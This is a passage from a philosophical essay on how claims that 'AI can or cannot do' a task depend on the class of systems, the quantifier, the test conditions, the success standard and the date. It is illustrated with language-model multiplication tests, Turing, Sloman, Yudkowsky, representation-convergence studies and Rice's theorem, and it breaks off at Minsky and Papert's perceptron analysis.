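# Which AI Systems a Claim About AI Is About

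## What a claim about "AI" has to specify

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. In everyday speech, "AI" also means the machines themselves. Chess programs, spam filters, devices that predict sepsis and chatbots such as ChatGPT are all called AI, though they work in quite different ways. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* describes two traditions behind the term. One began at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth and treats AI as a research programme for building intelligent agents out of computers. The other treats AI as a set of methods, such as search, logic programming and machine learning.

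Müller lists "What can AI do?" as one of three basic questions in the philosophy of the subject. People tend to answer it with a sentence of the form "AI can do T" or "AI cannot do T", where T is some task. Such a sentence has no definite truth value until the speaker settles five things:

- the class, meaning the set of AI systems that the claim is about;
- the quantifier, meaning how much of the class the claim covers: every system, at least one, most, a typical one, or those that exist today;
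- the conditions, such as the time allowed, the wording of the instructions and the tools at hand;
- the standard of success;
- the date.

The quantifier determines what evidence bears on the claim. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, which is about every system in the class. An existence claim is about at least one system, so a single example proves it. A proportion claim, about most systems, needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns weights to the members of the class, because "most" has no meaning without one. A claim about "a typical system" is vaguer still, because someone has to define "typical".

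Two recent papers report seemingly opposite results on whether language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece, can add. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) write that modern AI systems "remain stubbornly bad at basic arithmetic" and fail at adding two numbers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) report that the leading models solve addition almost perfectly. Both groups tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Bie and colleagues used whole numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer, while Kreitner and colleagues used numbers with at most 15 significant digits. Both findings can be right because the test conditions differed, so a claim about whether AI can add has to specify those conditions.

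### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

Let T be the multiplication of two 20-digit numbers. The product has 39 or 40 digits, and the school method computes it with 400 single-digit products (20 × 20) and a long series of carries. This method is an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that always gives the right result if one follows it to the end.

A calculator program that stores whole numbers at full length will give the exact product every time. Many programs instead keep roughly the first 16 digits and round off the rest, which is accurate enough for most purposes but not for this one. People can miss this rounding. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test of language models, the answer key was the product of two nine-digit numbers, which the programming language JavaScript had rounded. So even the claim "a calculator can do T" depends on which calculator is used and whether the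 user wants all 40 digits or only the leading ones.

For a language model without tools, the answer varies far more, and the tests described here stop well short of 20 digits by 20 digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 products, none larger than three digits by four. They limited each answer to ten tokens (the pieces of text, sometimes single digits, that a model produces one at a time), which leaves almost no room for working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% of the three-by-four products right, which refutes the claim that every language model can do T under those conditions. Qwen3.5-2B gave the exact answer to 56.4% of all the problems, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Most of those wrong answers would count as successes for someone who wanted a rough estimate, but not for someone adding up an invoice.

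*LLM Mental Math* tested multiplication with one pair of numbers at each of seven sizes and five attempts per pair. In June 2026 three strong models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, got all 35 answers right, including nine digits by nine. In May 2025 no model had solved the nine-digit problem. The date may not explain the whole difference, because the 2025 round used a rounded answer key that an exact answer would not have matched, and the author did not rerun the older models. The improvement also did not extend to every model, since Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10 out of 35 in the 2026 round.

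Test conditions matter at least as much. In multiplication tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 97.8% when it could reason at greatest length before answering and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's corresponding scores were 42.2% and 20.6%. Successful hard calculations took roughly 5,000 to 30,000 tokens each. Outsiders cannot always check whether a model used tools. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that the proprietary ones did so undetected, so they treat those models' scores as an upper bound.

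A perfect score at nine digits does not establish that the best current models can do T reliably, though they can probably do it some of the time if they have room for long working. Bie and colleagues found that many carrying errors in addition look like independent accidents. If a model makes each such error with probability *p*, and a sum has *n* places where the error can occur, the chance of getting through without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose a model similarly gets one single-digit product in a thousand wrong. A nine-by-nine multiplication has 81 of these products, and the model would finish without an error about 92% of the time. A twenty-by-twenty multiplication has 400, and the figure drops to about 67%. This is only a rough analogy, since Bolton and colleagues found that a different model of addition errors did not carry over to multiplication.

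A code tool lets the same model write a line of code and have a separate program run it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) explains that the result is then exact by construction, through "externalization rather than by improving the model". Errors can still occur between the model and the tool. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at long addition than the other systems that Bie and colleagues tested, and its remaining errors came when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result. The claim "can do T" is true of the model with the tool, but the claim "will get T right every time" is not.

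The last option is a claim about all possible AI systems. The universal claim is false, because someone could build an AI system that answers "zero" to every arithmetic question. The existence claim is true because, as Müller notes, a universal computer can run any algorithm, and a designer can put long multiplication into an AI system as a routine. The proportion claim can't be judged true or false until someone specifies how to measure the set of possible systems. None of these claims needs a date, because a possible system need not exist yet.

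### Model, harness and deployment

The code tool changed the answer without changing any of the network's parameters, so it helps to have separate words for the parts. A model is a trained network and its parameters. The harness is the software that runs the model on a task, including its prompts, memory, tools and retries. An AI system is a model or program together with its harness and whatever else it needs to act. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes much the same distinction, counting trained models as parts of AI systems rather than as AI systems themselves. Deployment is separate from the system and covers who uses it, where, for what purpose and with what access.

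*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Qwen3 models could run code on a reasoning task. Researchers then switched execution off for the next step but left the models the record of their earlier work. Accuracy on that step fell to between 0 and 0.4%, about what guessing would give (one in 220). The claim that "Qwen3 can do this" was therefore true only of the system that combined the model with code execution.

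A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, and a disposition is what it tends to do under them. The two can differ even in arithmetic and mathematics. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports 400 runs in which Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had a code tool available and almost never called it. After further training, versions with 4 and 30 billion parameters did mix code into their reasoning. Testing what the models could do with the tool before that training would therefore be a poor way to predict what a user would get from them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a system can't do something because it rarely does it in ordinary use. The system may do it readily once somebody changes the prompt.

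### Dividing systems into classes

Most arguments about AI systems divide them by architecture, goals, capability or deployment. A system's architecture is the structure it uses to compute its outputs. *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence* (Lyre, 2020) contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Deep Blue searched through positions using rules that people had written. AlphaGo used a deep neural network and learned from human games and play against itself.

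Systems with the same architecture can have different goals. Two chess programs may share an engine, for example, but one may play to win and the other to keep a beginner's game close. Dividing systems by capability would separate Deep Blue, which could only play chess, from AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi. Dividing them by deployment would separate a language model that drafts office emails from the same model when a tax authority uses it to decide whom to audit.

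A partition divides a space of systems into classes that do not overlap and together cover the whole space. "Language models" and "systems that use tools" do not form a partition, because many systems are both and some are neither. A partition is good or bad only relative to a question, because the systems within each class should be alike in whatever the question is about.

Architecture is a poor guide to whether a system will return an exact product. University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments with a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network got under 1% of four-digit multiplications right with standard training and 99% with an additional training objective, though its architecture was the same. For this question, it is more useful to separate systems that send every product through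 exact whole-number arithmetic from systems that do not. This puts the rounding calculator in the same class as a language model without tools, because neither uses exact arithmetic for every product. The same grouping would be useless for a question about how much electricity a multiplication uses.

For properties that come in degrees, a profile may serve better than a partition. A profile describes a system by its degree on several dimensions. Lyre starts with three: how far a system learns for itself, how widely its abilities generalize, and how well its symbols connect to the things they stand for. He later splits these into ten. Deep Blue ranks near the bottom on self-learning and AlphaGo well above it, and a profile can record that difference without a cutoff for what counts as a "learning system". Universal claims and rules do need a class, however, and getting one from a profile requires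 choosing a threshold.

### Generic sentences

"AI hallucinates" (produces fluent falsehoods) doesn't specify whether it means all AI systems, most or some. Linguists and philosophers call such sentences generic. Generic sentences tolerate exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is accepted as true although some dogs have three, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is accepted although most mosquitoes don't. This makes generic sentences hard to refute, because a chess program that has never hallucinated, or a chatbot that answered a thousand questions correctly, counts only as an exception.

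A reader can take a generic sentence about AI as a claim about nearly all systems, while its defender needs it to hold for only a few. For example, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) has a generic title, but the paper reverse-engineers a transformer that did learn multiplication, through an unusual training method. According to the University of Chicago article on the work, even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. Yet by May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models had solved multiplication problems up to seven digits by seven in *LLM Mental Math*. That informal test used only one pair of numbers per size, so it is weak evidence that the models were reliable, but it is enough to cast doubt on a universal claim about the best systems of the time.

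A refutable version would be "In 2026 Gemma 4 E2B, with no tools and at most ten tokens per answer, multiplied fewer than 1% of three-digit by four-digit pairs exactly." This fills in all five blanks, and anyone with the model can check it.

### Natural kinds and kinds of artifact

A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can state it for gold in general, because all gold shares an atomic structure that explains how it melts. Philosophers call such a grouping a natural kind. Its members belong together because of how the world is, not because of anyone's purpose in sorting them, so what we learn about some members tends to hold for the rest. "Things that weigh under a kilogram" is a clear class, but it supports almost no such inferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, denies that AIs form a natural class. If he is right, evidence about one AI system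 does not apply to another merely because both are called AI.

AI systems are a harder case because they are artifacts. Ferrario recounts a tradition, going back to Aristotle, which holds that artifacts lack the inner principles that make seaweed or mammoths real kinds. The philosopher E. J. Lowe made an exception for complex machines such as clocks and engines, whose parts work together under engineering principles. In 2009, Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas proposed a more detailed test. Artifacts with the same function belong to the same kind, and two of them count as the same artifact within that kind if they also share an operating principle (the rules by which the parts together achieve the purpose) and a normal configuration (the generally accepted shape and arrangement of the parts). Aeroplanes and rockets are one kind by function, since both fly, but they differ in operating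 principle and configuration.

Ferrario tries this test on AI systems and finds that only the function carries over easily. He calls it the techno-function and states it in the form "to predict, recognize or generate X using Y". Medical AI, for example, has no single operating principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the norms of the place that uses it. Most AI systems also have no standard configuration. He replaces these two criteria with trustworthiness, which consists of a list of commitments, such as keeping accuracy above 90%, and a level that expresses how well the system meets them over time. He calls the list a "trustworthiness profile", a narrower use of the word than Lyre's dimensions would suggest. Two systems of one kind are the same at a given time if they have the same commitments and the same level.

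In the theory, kinds of AI system nest. "Predictors" includes both sepsis monitors and military targeting software, and each added detail about inputs or model narrows the kind, so anyone making a claim about AI has to choose a level of description before generalizing. The theory also makes deployment and date part of a system's identity. In one of Ferrario's examples, two hospitals buy copies of the same tool for detecting small bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often and on carefully prepared data, the other rarely and badly, and after a while they no longer have the same system. "This tool detects small fractures" may then be true at only one of the hospitals.

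The criterion is less helpful for questions about performance. In Ferrario's simplest illustration, a system has level 1 whenever its accuracy is at least 90%, so tools with 91% and 99% accuracy would count as identical. That could be enough for a regulator checking whether a device still meets the terms of its approval, but a surgeon choosing between the two tools would need to know the difference in accuracy.

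## Which machines Turing, Sloman and Yudkowsky were asking about

Under Ferrario's nested kinds, the speaker chooses how wide a class to talk about, as writers on machine intelligence have done since before the field had a name. Alan Turing, the mathematician who set out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, narrowed the class until his question was definite. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher of AI, wanted researchers to map the class first, and Yudkowsky warned against generalizing about the whole class.

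### Turing's digital computers

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it. He says that defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he describes a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he can't see and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

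The game sets a standard of success but leaves "machine" undefined. Turing would like the definition to allow every engineering technique, to include machines whose builders can't fully explain them because they built them by experiment, and to exclude people born in the usual way. He finds these conditions hard to reconcile because biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he would not want to call that constructing a thinking machine. So he stops insisting on every technique and admits only digital computers, the machines that had prompted interest in the question.

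Turing defends his seemingly drastic restriction to digital computers with an argument about universality. A digital computer has a store, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that follows the instructions in the store in the right order. It belongs to a wider group that he calls discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for each present position and lever setting. Anyone with the table can predict the wheel's movements, and so can a digital computer that has the table in its store.

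The same reasoning works for any discrete-state machine, however many states it has. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states. Given enough storage and speed, one digital computer can imitate all such machines, with a new program for each. An interrogator who saw only typed answers could not tell the imitation from the original, so allowing other discrete-state machines into the game would not add any new way of playing it.

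A weaker version of the argument applies to continuous machines, which include the nervous system. Turing considers a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with smoothly varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly which digits the analyser would give for π, but it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart, so the imitation is good enough for a game of typed answers. A machine and its imitation may still differ a great deal in energy use or in how long a calculation takes, and Turing sets speed aside when he calls all digital computers equivalent.

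Some digital computers were already working in 1950, so Turing considers why the experiment shouldn't just be tried on them. He replies that he is not asking "whether all digital computers would do well in the game", nor whether the existing ones would, but whether any imaginable ones would. The claim in question is that some possible computer would do well, so the failure of every computer in 1950 would not have refuted it. Because digital computers are universal, Turing can replace this question about many machines with one about programs for a single computer, which is whether the right program would let it play the game well, given enough storage and speed.

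We can infer little about what anyone will build from such a broad existence claim. Turing separately states his belief that in about fifty years it will be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> to play so well that an average interrogator has no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This forecast specifies the class, the quantifier, the conditions, the standard and the date. It is still easier to confirm than to refute, because one successful program by 2000 would have confirmed it, whereas the lack of one might only have meant that nobody had written it.

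### "Machines can never do X"

Turing lists things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. People usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspects that most rest on induction. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, built for one narrow job and useless for anything slightly different, concludes that any machine must be like that. Turing compares him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

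The induction goes wrong because the sample differs from the wider class in a relevant way. Turing thinks many of the familiar limitations came from most machines having very little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was rare, and he treats the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour as just a complaint about storage. His explanation gives a reason why the machines people had seen were poor evidence about machines with more storage, but it doesn't establish that a machine with a large store would be kind or funny.

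The claim that "machines cannot make mistakes" fails in a different way, by shifting from one class of machines to another. If "mistake" means a malfunction, the claim is true of abstract machines, the kind that mathematicians reason about, because their definition rules out faults. If "mistake" means a false answer, the claim is false even of abstract machines, since one that works perfectly might print only "0 = 1".

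Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed in the nineteenth century and never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted the remark in 1949 and pointed out that it leaves open whether someone could later build electronic equipment that would "think for itself", though he saw no sign of this in the machines of the time. Turing agrees and adds that the Engine was a universal computer, so if any discrete-state machine can think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it with enough storage and speed and a suitable program. Lovelace had evidence only about the Engine with the programs that she and Babbage had in mind.

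The most serious objection in the paper comes from mathematics. Turing had proved in 1937 that every digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, faces some yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. These questions describe a machine and ask whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything. Some people concluded that human minds are superior because they escape this limit. Turing replies that nobody has proved that human minds escape it. He adds that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine. Another machine may answer the same question correctly, and there is no way of "triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

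His reply depends on the order of two quantifiers. The theorem shows that for every machine there is a question it fails. It does not show that there is a question every machine fails, and no yes-or-no question with a definite answer could be one. If one machine always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them will be right, though neither has worked anything out. The theorem still implies that no machine answers all such questions correctly, but it does not identify a task that is beyond all machines, which the objectors needed if they wanted to point to something that people can do and machines can't.

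### Sloman's map

Turing could restrict the class so sharply because he was asking about a single game. Sloman's 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* is about a much larger class. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains that the phrase covers the animal minds that have evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build.

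*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) summarizes Sloman's paper as holding that "behaving systems" include several sorts of mind and that the space of these systems has many discontinuities. Sloman therefore did not want to divide them into minds and non-minds. A single boundary would hide most of the differences between them, and so would a smooth scale from no mind to full mind.

*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives an example of such a discontinuity, between purely reactive systems and deliberative ones. A reactive system responds as soon as the conditions for a response hold, unless another reaction blocks it. A deliberative system can first set out several possible actions, compare them and choose one. Sloman suggests that insects may be purely reactive. Making a reactive system faster is a continuous change that wouldn't make it deliberative,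 because it would still lack a mechanism for comparing possible actions before acting.

In 1984 Sloman proposed studying the space of possible minds at two levels. The descriptive level is a survey of what different systems can do, and the exploratory level is a study of which virtual machines could explain those abilities. A virtual machine, such as an operating system, exists through software, and engineers can describe it without mentioning circuits. For example, one chess program may look up its first ten moves in a table, while another finds the same ten by searching. A description of the moves alone would put both programs in one class. Predicting which will cope with an unfamiliar position also requires the exploratory level, because the answer depends on how each program chooses its moves.

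Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties that the 1984 paper uses to divide the space. They include whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can be reprogrammed, whether it can model other minds, whether it can put off a goal, and whether its plans are fixed. Fourteen are two-way contrasts, which would yield 16,384 combinations if they could all vary independently. They surely can't, since a system with no goals has none to put off, but the number gives an idea of how much the words "mind" and "non-mind" leave out.

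Besides design space, which contains the possible designs for behaving systems, Sloman's later work describes niche space, which contains the possible sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A niche supplies the conditions and the standard of success needed to compare architectures. One design can suit several niches and several designs can suit one niche, and Sloman expects comparing designs to produce a list of trade-offs more often than a yes or no. He thinks the Turing test covers a tiny part of niche space. A machine that passed it easily might be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely or to control a robot.

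He also asks which changes can lead from one design to another. A frog's egg becomes a tadpole and then a frog within one life, but he suspects that no manipulation of its environment would turn it into a giraffe. He regards it as an open research question whether a program that can write only low-level code could extend itself by inventing higher-level programming languages. Claiming that no later version of a system could do X is therefore different from claiming that the current system can't, because it requires knowing how the system can change.

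Sloman applied the same approach to consciousness in his 2010 paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*. Most people say that someone asleep is unconscious, but also that a sleepwalker must see the door handle to open the door, and that anyone who sees is conscious. Sloman concludes that no single clear notion lies behind the word, and he proposes replacing questions about "it" with many questions about what particular designs can do. "Introspection" has a similar problem. If it means using information about one's own state, then a program that checks whether two of its registers hold the same value introspects, and so does every interesting program. He therefore defines a narrower class by its mechanism. A system in that class has a part that observes the rest while the rest keeps running, and that part stores what it observes as general descriptions it can reuse.

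That definition is useful because an engineer can use it to decide whether a design qualifies. The larger project has advanced less. In 1996 Sloman wrote that little was known about the space of possible architectures, and in 2010 he wrote that researchers still lacked a good set of concepts for describing requirements and designs. Without shared concepts, two people can't easily compare parts of that space.

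### Yudkowsky's trillion bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is about the same space, and it explains why he denies that AIs form a natural class. Human beings resemble one another because they share a brain architecture, and a sexually reproducing species can't vary too widely. Nothing similar limits how much AI designs can differ. He describes a map on which all human minds fit into a small dot within the space of minds in general. That space lies within a larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection.

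He then considers only the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A string of a trillion bits can take 2 to the trillionth power different values, a number with about 301 billion digits. He says a claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do. In his view, people who think they know what any mind would do have often just imagined themselves in its place. He recommends asking how a particular mind's makeup causes it to act as it does.

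The probability that a universal claim is false depends not only on the number of possible exceptions but also on how likely each one is and whether they are independent. If each of *N* minds has an independent probability *p* of being an exception, the claim holds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *N* as large as Yudkowsky's, the claim would almost certainly be false even if *p* were one divided by a number with a million digits. But the minds in the space are not independent draws, and a single reason can determine whether the claim holds for all of them. If that reason makes *p* zero, the claim holds however large *N* is.

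Computability theory supplies such reasons. Turing's theorem implies that no program of any length correctly answers every question of the form he described. The claim that some trillion-bit program does so is therefore false, even though it has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be true. Physics supplies other reasons. If messages can't travel faster than light, no physical system can send one that does, whatever program it runs. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he says only that the space contains a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property. That excludes the impossible program but doesn't clearly exclude a mind that signals faster than light, because a description can be logically consistent and still conflict with physics.

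Yudkowsky's advice is sound as a rule about the burden of proof. Anyone who makes a universal claim about minds must give a reason that applies to all of them, not just a survey of familiar cases. Turing made much the same complaint about people who generalized from the machines they had seen. The number in Yudkowsky's argument makes it more vivid but doesn't strengthen it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that animals, plants and bacteria share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that makes the fuel of cells, and suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Phil Goetz was one of several readers who objected when the argument appeared. He agreed that the space of minds is very large but thought the biological argument invalid, because ATP synthase is a building block and the same Lego bricks can make very different things. He added that nearly every English document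 contains the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. His point also counts against assuming that two language models behave alike because they are built from the same components.

Another reader asked what "mind" meant. Yudkowsky had counted human brains as minds but not natural selection, without giving a rule for telling them apart, and the reader proposed dropping the word. The number of possible minds also depends on what the word means. The figure of 2 to the trillionth power is a count of strings of bits. Many of those strings would encode nothing that works, and many others would encode versions of a mind that all behave the same way, so the number of minds that differ in any interesting way is smaller by an unknown amount.

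Yudkowsky called AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, stupid, saying it could not recognize itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected and asked for a proof. Another reader suggested that AIXI with a camera and a mirror would learn to print "I recognize myself" if someone rewarded it for doing so. Although the claim was about a single design defined by equations, the disagreement still depended on the conditions and on what would count as recognition.

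Human engineers will only ever reach a small part of the space of possible minds, a region Yampolskiy describes as tiny but probably the best explored. Whether Yudkowsky's argument undermines a claim about AI therefore depends on which AIs the speaker meant. If "AIs" means all possible minds, almost any generalization is rash. But somebody who asks in 2026 what AIs do with confidential documents probably means the systems now on sale. Those are few enough to test, so experiments can show what they have in common.

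### How alike separately trained models are

One set of experiments compares neural networks' representations, the long lists of numbers they produce internally when they process a picture or a sentence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if the models differ in architecture, in training data, or in whether they handle images or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, findings about the inner workings of one capable model are more likely to hold for others.

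The evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure likeness. For a common local measure, they give two models the same *n* inputs. For each input, they find the *k* inputs with the nearest representations in each model, then take the share that the two sets have in common. The score is the average of these shares. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare the numerical pattern of similarities across all the inputs.

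Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that a larger network can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to other models. Two unrelated models should score close to zero. On the neighbour measure, their expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* inputs, or about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. On global measures such as CKA, the chance score grows with the length of the representation relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 chance scores will be well above the average.

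Their correction shuffles one model's inputs, so that its representation of a picture is paired with the other model's representation of an unrelated text. They repeat this many times, searching all the layers each time, and use the results to set a threshold that scores would rarely exceed by chance. Scores below the threshold become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match still counts as 1. With a threshold of 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The models still agreed significantly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

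*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on numerical values. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all of a model's inputs by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links two models share. On this measure, more capable models did converge, even after the correction for chance. When the researchers also required the shared links to match in length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, and the same happened with the neighbour measure. On their account, models converge on which things are related to which.

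Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the rival hypotheses differ because their supporters use different criteria of alignment, and that all these criteria fit into one mathematical ordering. They also find that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet across runs. So "models converge" is another generic sentence that needs a standard of success before anyone can test it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to, and that the measured similarity depends on the chosen inputs as well as the models.

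Other results narrow the class of models to which any convergence applies. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that generalize well agree more with one another and with activity in the human visual system than weaker models do. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) finds a similar link between capability and agreement among models trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Its evidence on size is much less clear, because the larger and smaller models in a family also shared an architecture and training data. Good performance may therefore be a better guide than size to which models will resemble each other.

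*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared a handful of language models and found that architecture family predicted alignment better than training organization or data source did. Architecture tends to go together with particular data and tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is harder to square with the hypothesis. Language models with random parameters, before any training, scored 0.864 on CKA, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared transformer design, and training made the models less alike in this experiment. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues correct for chance, so neither raw score means much by itself.

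*Convergence Without Understanding* also found that models with similar representations still disagreed in their reasoning. Two networks can both place "dog" near "wolf" yet draw different conclusions about dogs. These experiments give some support to generalizing about representations across capable trained networks, particularly about which inputs the networks treat as related, but much less to generalizing about behaviour. They don't test Yudkowsky's claim about minds in general, because every model studied came from the small region of possible minds that engineers have already reached.

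### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines the larger space precisely by treating minds as software. He argues that if materialism is true, a computer could in principle accurately simulate any animal or human mind, so the space of minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when run in a suitable body or environment. Each program is a string of binary digits, which is also a whole number, so every mind has a number and a list could contain them all.

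A list of possible minds would never end. Take a mind with a favourite number *N* and copy it, changing the favourite to *N* + 1. If a difference of one fact is enough to make a new mind, repeating this step produces infinitely many. Yampolskiy gives another proof, in which each new mind pauses a little longer after every step of computation. Hardly anyone would care about the differences between the minds in either proof. The number of possible minds is therefore a poor guide to how varied they are, and any claim about "most minds" would still need a measure over them.

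To generate the list, Yampolskiy proposes going through the whole numbers in order, checking whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. The checking is the hard part because of a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. Yampolskiy describes it loosely, as making it impossible to determine non-trivial properties of random programs. More exactly, Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. The properties he meant concern which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how its code is written, and such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

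Exact multiplication shows why. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can look at any program and report whether it multiplies every pair of whole numbers correctly. Now take some other program P and an input for it, and suppose we want to know whether P will ever finish running. We write a new program, Q, which does the following:

1. It receives two numbers and sets them aside.
2. It runs P on the chosen input and ignores whatever P produces.
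3. If P finishes, it multiplies the two numbers by the school method and prints the product.

If P eventually finishes, Q is a slow but perfect multiplier, but if P runs for ever, Q never prints anything and so is not a multiplier. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on Q to determine whether P finishes. But the undecidability of the halting problem, a result that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s, means that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist. With small changes, the same construction works for other properties of behaviour, which would include "exhibits intelligence" if somebody defined it exactly.

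The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as programmers do for the school method of multiplication. It also applies only to programs with unlimited storage. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could follow its run until it stopped or repeated a state. On Turing's Manchester machine, that might take about 10<sup>50,000</sup> steps, which is too many to be practical.

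Classifying programs by how they are built avoids the difficulty. A checker can read a program's text and establish whether it is shorter than a million characters or contains a certain routine. Suppose we define a class of programs that only read two numbers, pass them to a long-multiplication routine that somebody has proved correct, and print the result. Membership is easy to check, and one proof covers every member. But the class leaves out all the programs that multiply correctly by other means, including some that nobody will ever recognize as correct.

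Yampolskiy's remedy is an arbitrary time limit on the check. One can decide whether a program gives a certain answer within a million steps by running it for that long and looking. But the limit changes the class, and it is hard to reconcile with his proof that uses ever longer pauses, because any fixed limit excludes every mind in that series slower than a certain point. The check would also need a definition of intelligence that a machine could apply, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that no universal test of intelligence exists.

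A time limit makes a question about a program's behaviour decidable in principle, but there may still be far too many inputs to test. A program that always stops within a second could in principle be run on every ordered pair of 20-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> pairs, and testing a billion a second would take more than 10<sup>23</sup> years. Testers therefore try a sample of pairs and estimate how often the program is right. To learn that it is right for all pairs, they have to examine how it works.

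## Impossibility proofs about one architecture, read as limits on AI

Examining how a system works can also prove that it will never do something, however long anyone trains it. Such a proof applies to all systems that satisfy its premises, but only to those. Readers have taken three such proofs as limits on neural networks, language models and human-like AI, respectively, but each proof was narrower than the conclusion readers drew from it.

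### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns from examples to sort patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed it in *Perceptrons* (1969). In their definition, a perceptron receives a finite grid of points, each either on or off, and applies a set of yes-or-no tests, each of which reads some of the points. It multiplies each result (1 or 0) by a weight, then outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Learning adjusts the weights but not the tests.

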